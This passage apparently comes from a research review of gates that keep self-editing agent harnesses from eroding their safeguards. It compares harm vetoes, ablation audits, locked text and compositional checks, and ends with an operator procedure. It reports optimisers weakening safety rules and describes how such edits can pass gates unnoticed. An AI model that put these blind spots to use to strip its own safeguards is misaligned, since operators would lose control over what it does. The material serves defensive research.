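| Greedy, with a large harm audit | 120 per new version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with an ablation audit | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Significance test | none | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

A gate with a **harm veto** rejects an edit if the new harness causes harm that the old one did not. This mainly protects the last working safeguard. With 120 trap runs for each new version, the veto kept every harness protected, but five of the six finished with a margin of 1. A veto with many trap runs is enough when each safeguard prevents a different harm, because any deletion causes harm that the audit can detect. In a version of OpsSim built that way, the same audit kept every safeguard in all six loops.

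An ablation audit tests what would happen if one more safeguard failed. The gate removes each remaining safeguard from the new harness in turn, runs trap tasks on each reduced version, and accepts the edit only if every version stays within the 5% limit. With exact measurements, this would preserve a margin of 2 against whole deletions. With 30 runs per safeguard, a reduced version that causes harm 10% of the time still passes about 18% of the time, so some harnesses fell to a margin of 1.

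In the version of OpsSim with costly safeguards, all six harnesses stayed protected under ablation audits, while four lost protection under the significance test. But the audited harnesses' solve rate was 35 percentage points lower than that of the harnesses produced by the greedy gate. The audit can also miss changes in wording. In all three loops where DeepSeek rewrote the text freely, it weakened the matching rule and the ablation gate accepted the change.

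The significance test has the best margin in the table, but it protects safeguards by rejecting almost everything. It accepted a real 7.5-point improvement only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. It also fails to protect a safeguard when deleting it clearly raises the score.

A system can keep its safety text read-only by restoring the original wording before it tests each edit. In four loops where DeepSeek could rewrite everything else, the final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than any other group with free rewriting. Their misuse rate under Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. In OpsSim, locking only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses protected and lowered success by 5 points.

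Locking text takes little effort, but somebody has to know which text matters. In one of the four final harnesses, a new tip against "extra profile/account checks" appeared outside the locked section, and a lock on the credential rules would not have stopped GEPA's change to the note template. The agent can also ignore text it can't edit. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends backing written safety rules with code that blocks forbidden actions.

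**Reference behaviour.** *Masked Erosion* cites a proposal to compare an edited safeguard's behaviour with that of a trusted version, instead of only checking that the safeguard is still there. This can catch a safeguard that an agent has left in place but weakened. If the comparison covers only the whole harness, it will still miss a deletion masked by other safeguards. The researchers projected that a whole-harness gate would keep harnesses protected under DeepSeek but let the average margin fall to about 1. Testing a safeguard with the others switched off reveals more. When the researchers did this with safeguards that DeepSeek had rewritten, the new versions allowed 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

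**A fresh audit when the model changes** can stop an operator from deploying a harness that the new model cannot use safely, though it does not preserve any safeguards. The audit may need only a few tasks. At a misuse rate of 57.5%, four independent trap tasks would expose the problem about 97% of the time, but smaller increases in misuse would take more tasks to detect. Retesting is also useful because, according to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, an edit that helps one model can make another perform worse. The paper suggests sharing an edit only if it harms none of the models in use, and keeping other edits in separate settings for each model.

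Cleaning up a harness can also remove protection. Some systems delete code that did not run during testing, and an emergency check may look like dead code because no emergency occurred. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends tests that deliberately cause a fault, so that the recovery code runs before a gate evaluates it.

### Edits that are safe only separately

Two accepted edits can cause harm together even if each is harmless alone and neither deletes a safeguard. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A prompt edit adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and a memory edit adds a new account to the list. Each edit is acceptable when tested against the original harness, but together they give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to have.

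The researchers combined updates that different tools had made to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools. They kept only pairs in which each update was safe and useful alone. On the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, 22 of 157 pairs (14%) were unsafe together. On a much broader benchmark, the figure was 19 of 1,243 (1.5%). They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were active. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B.

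Testing every combination of updates soon becomes impractical as they accumulate. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which updates might interact and check a combination when the agent is about to act on it. This reduced unsafe combinations to at most 1.3% of cases and required a check on 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions.

Checks that stay the same from one version to the next can also catch problems that build up over several versions. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that reruns its original safety checks at every release and records whether they still hold without modification. Whether this preserves backup safeguards depends on what the checks measure. A check that measures only harm would accept the deletion of one safeguard if another still prevented the harm, but a check that requires two independent safeguards would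 reject it.

*SHE* (2026) lets a system edit its own safeguards after studying past failures. According to *Masked Erosion*, the system accepts a safety edit only if it improves safety without reducing usefulness. This rule should stop most masked deletions, since they leave measured safety unchanged, but only if the system classifies them as safety edits. It could miss a change like GEPA's new note template, which looked like an ordinary improvement.

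### A procedure for an operator

1. List the harms that matter and the safeguards against each one. Put permissions, grading code, logs and safety text where the agent cannot change them.
2. Record the exact model, the starting harness and the parts the agent may edit. Gertler and colleagues also recommend recording the settings at the start and end of each run, because a harness can change in between.
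3. Run trap tasks with all safeguards in place, then with each one removed in turn, using the model that will do the work. If removing one safeguard causes harm, add a backup or require a person to approve any change to it.
4. Test each proposed edit and the current harness on the same tasks. Require reliable evidence of a gain, and read the list of tasks that the edit broke.
5. If an edit touches a safeguard, or any text about the actions it controls, repeat step 3 on the edited harness and have a person approve the change. Do this even if the edit clearly raises the score.
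6. At regular intervals, compare the current harness with an older trusted version on tasks that no gate has used. Keep all the accepted edits active during this test.
7. Repeat step 3 before switching to another model, adding a tool or changing the permission rules. Keep the previous combination of model and harness available until the new one passes.
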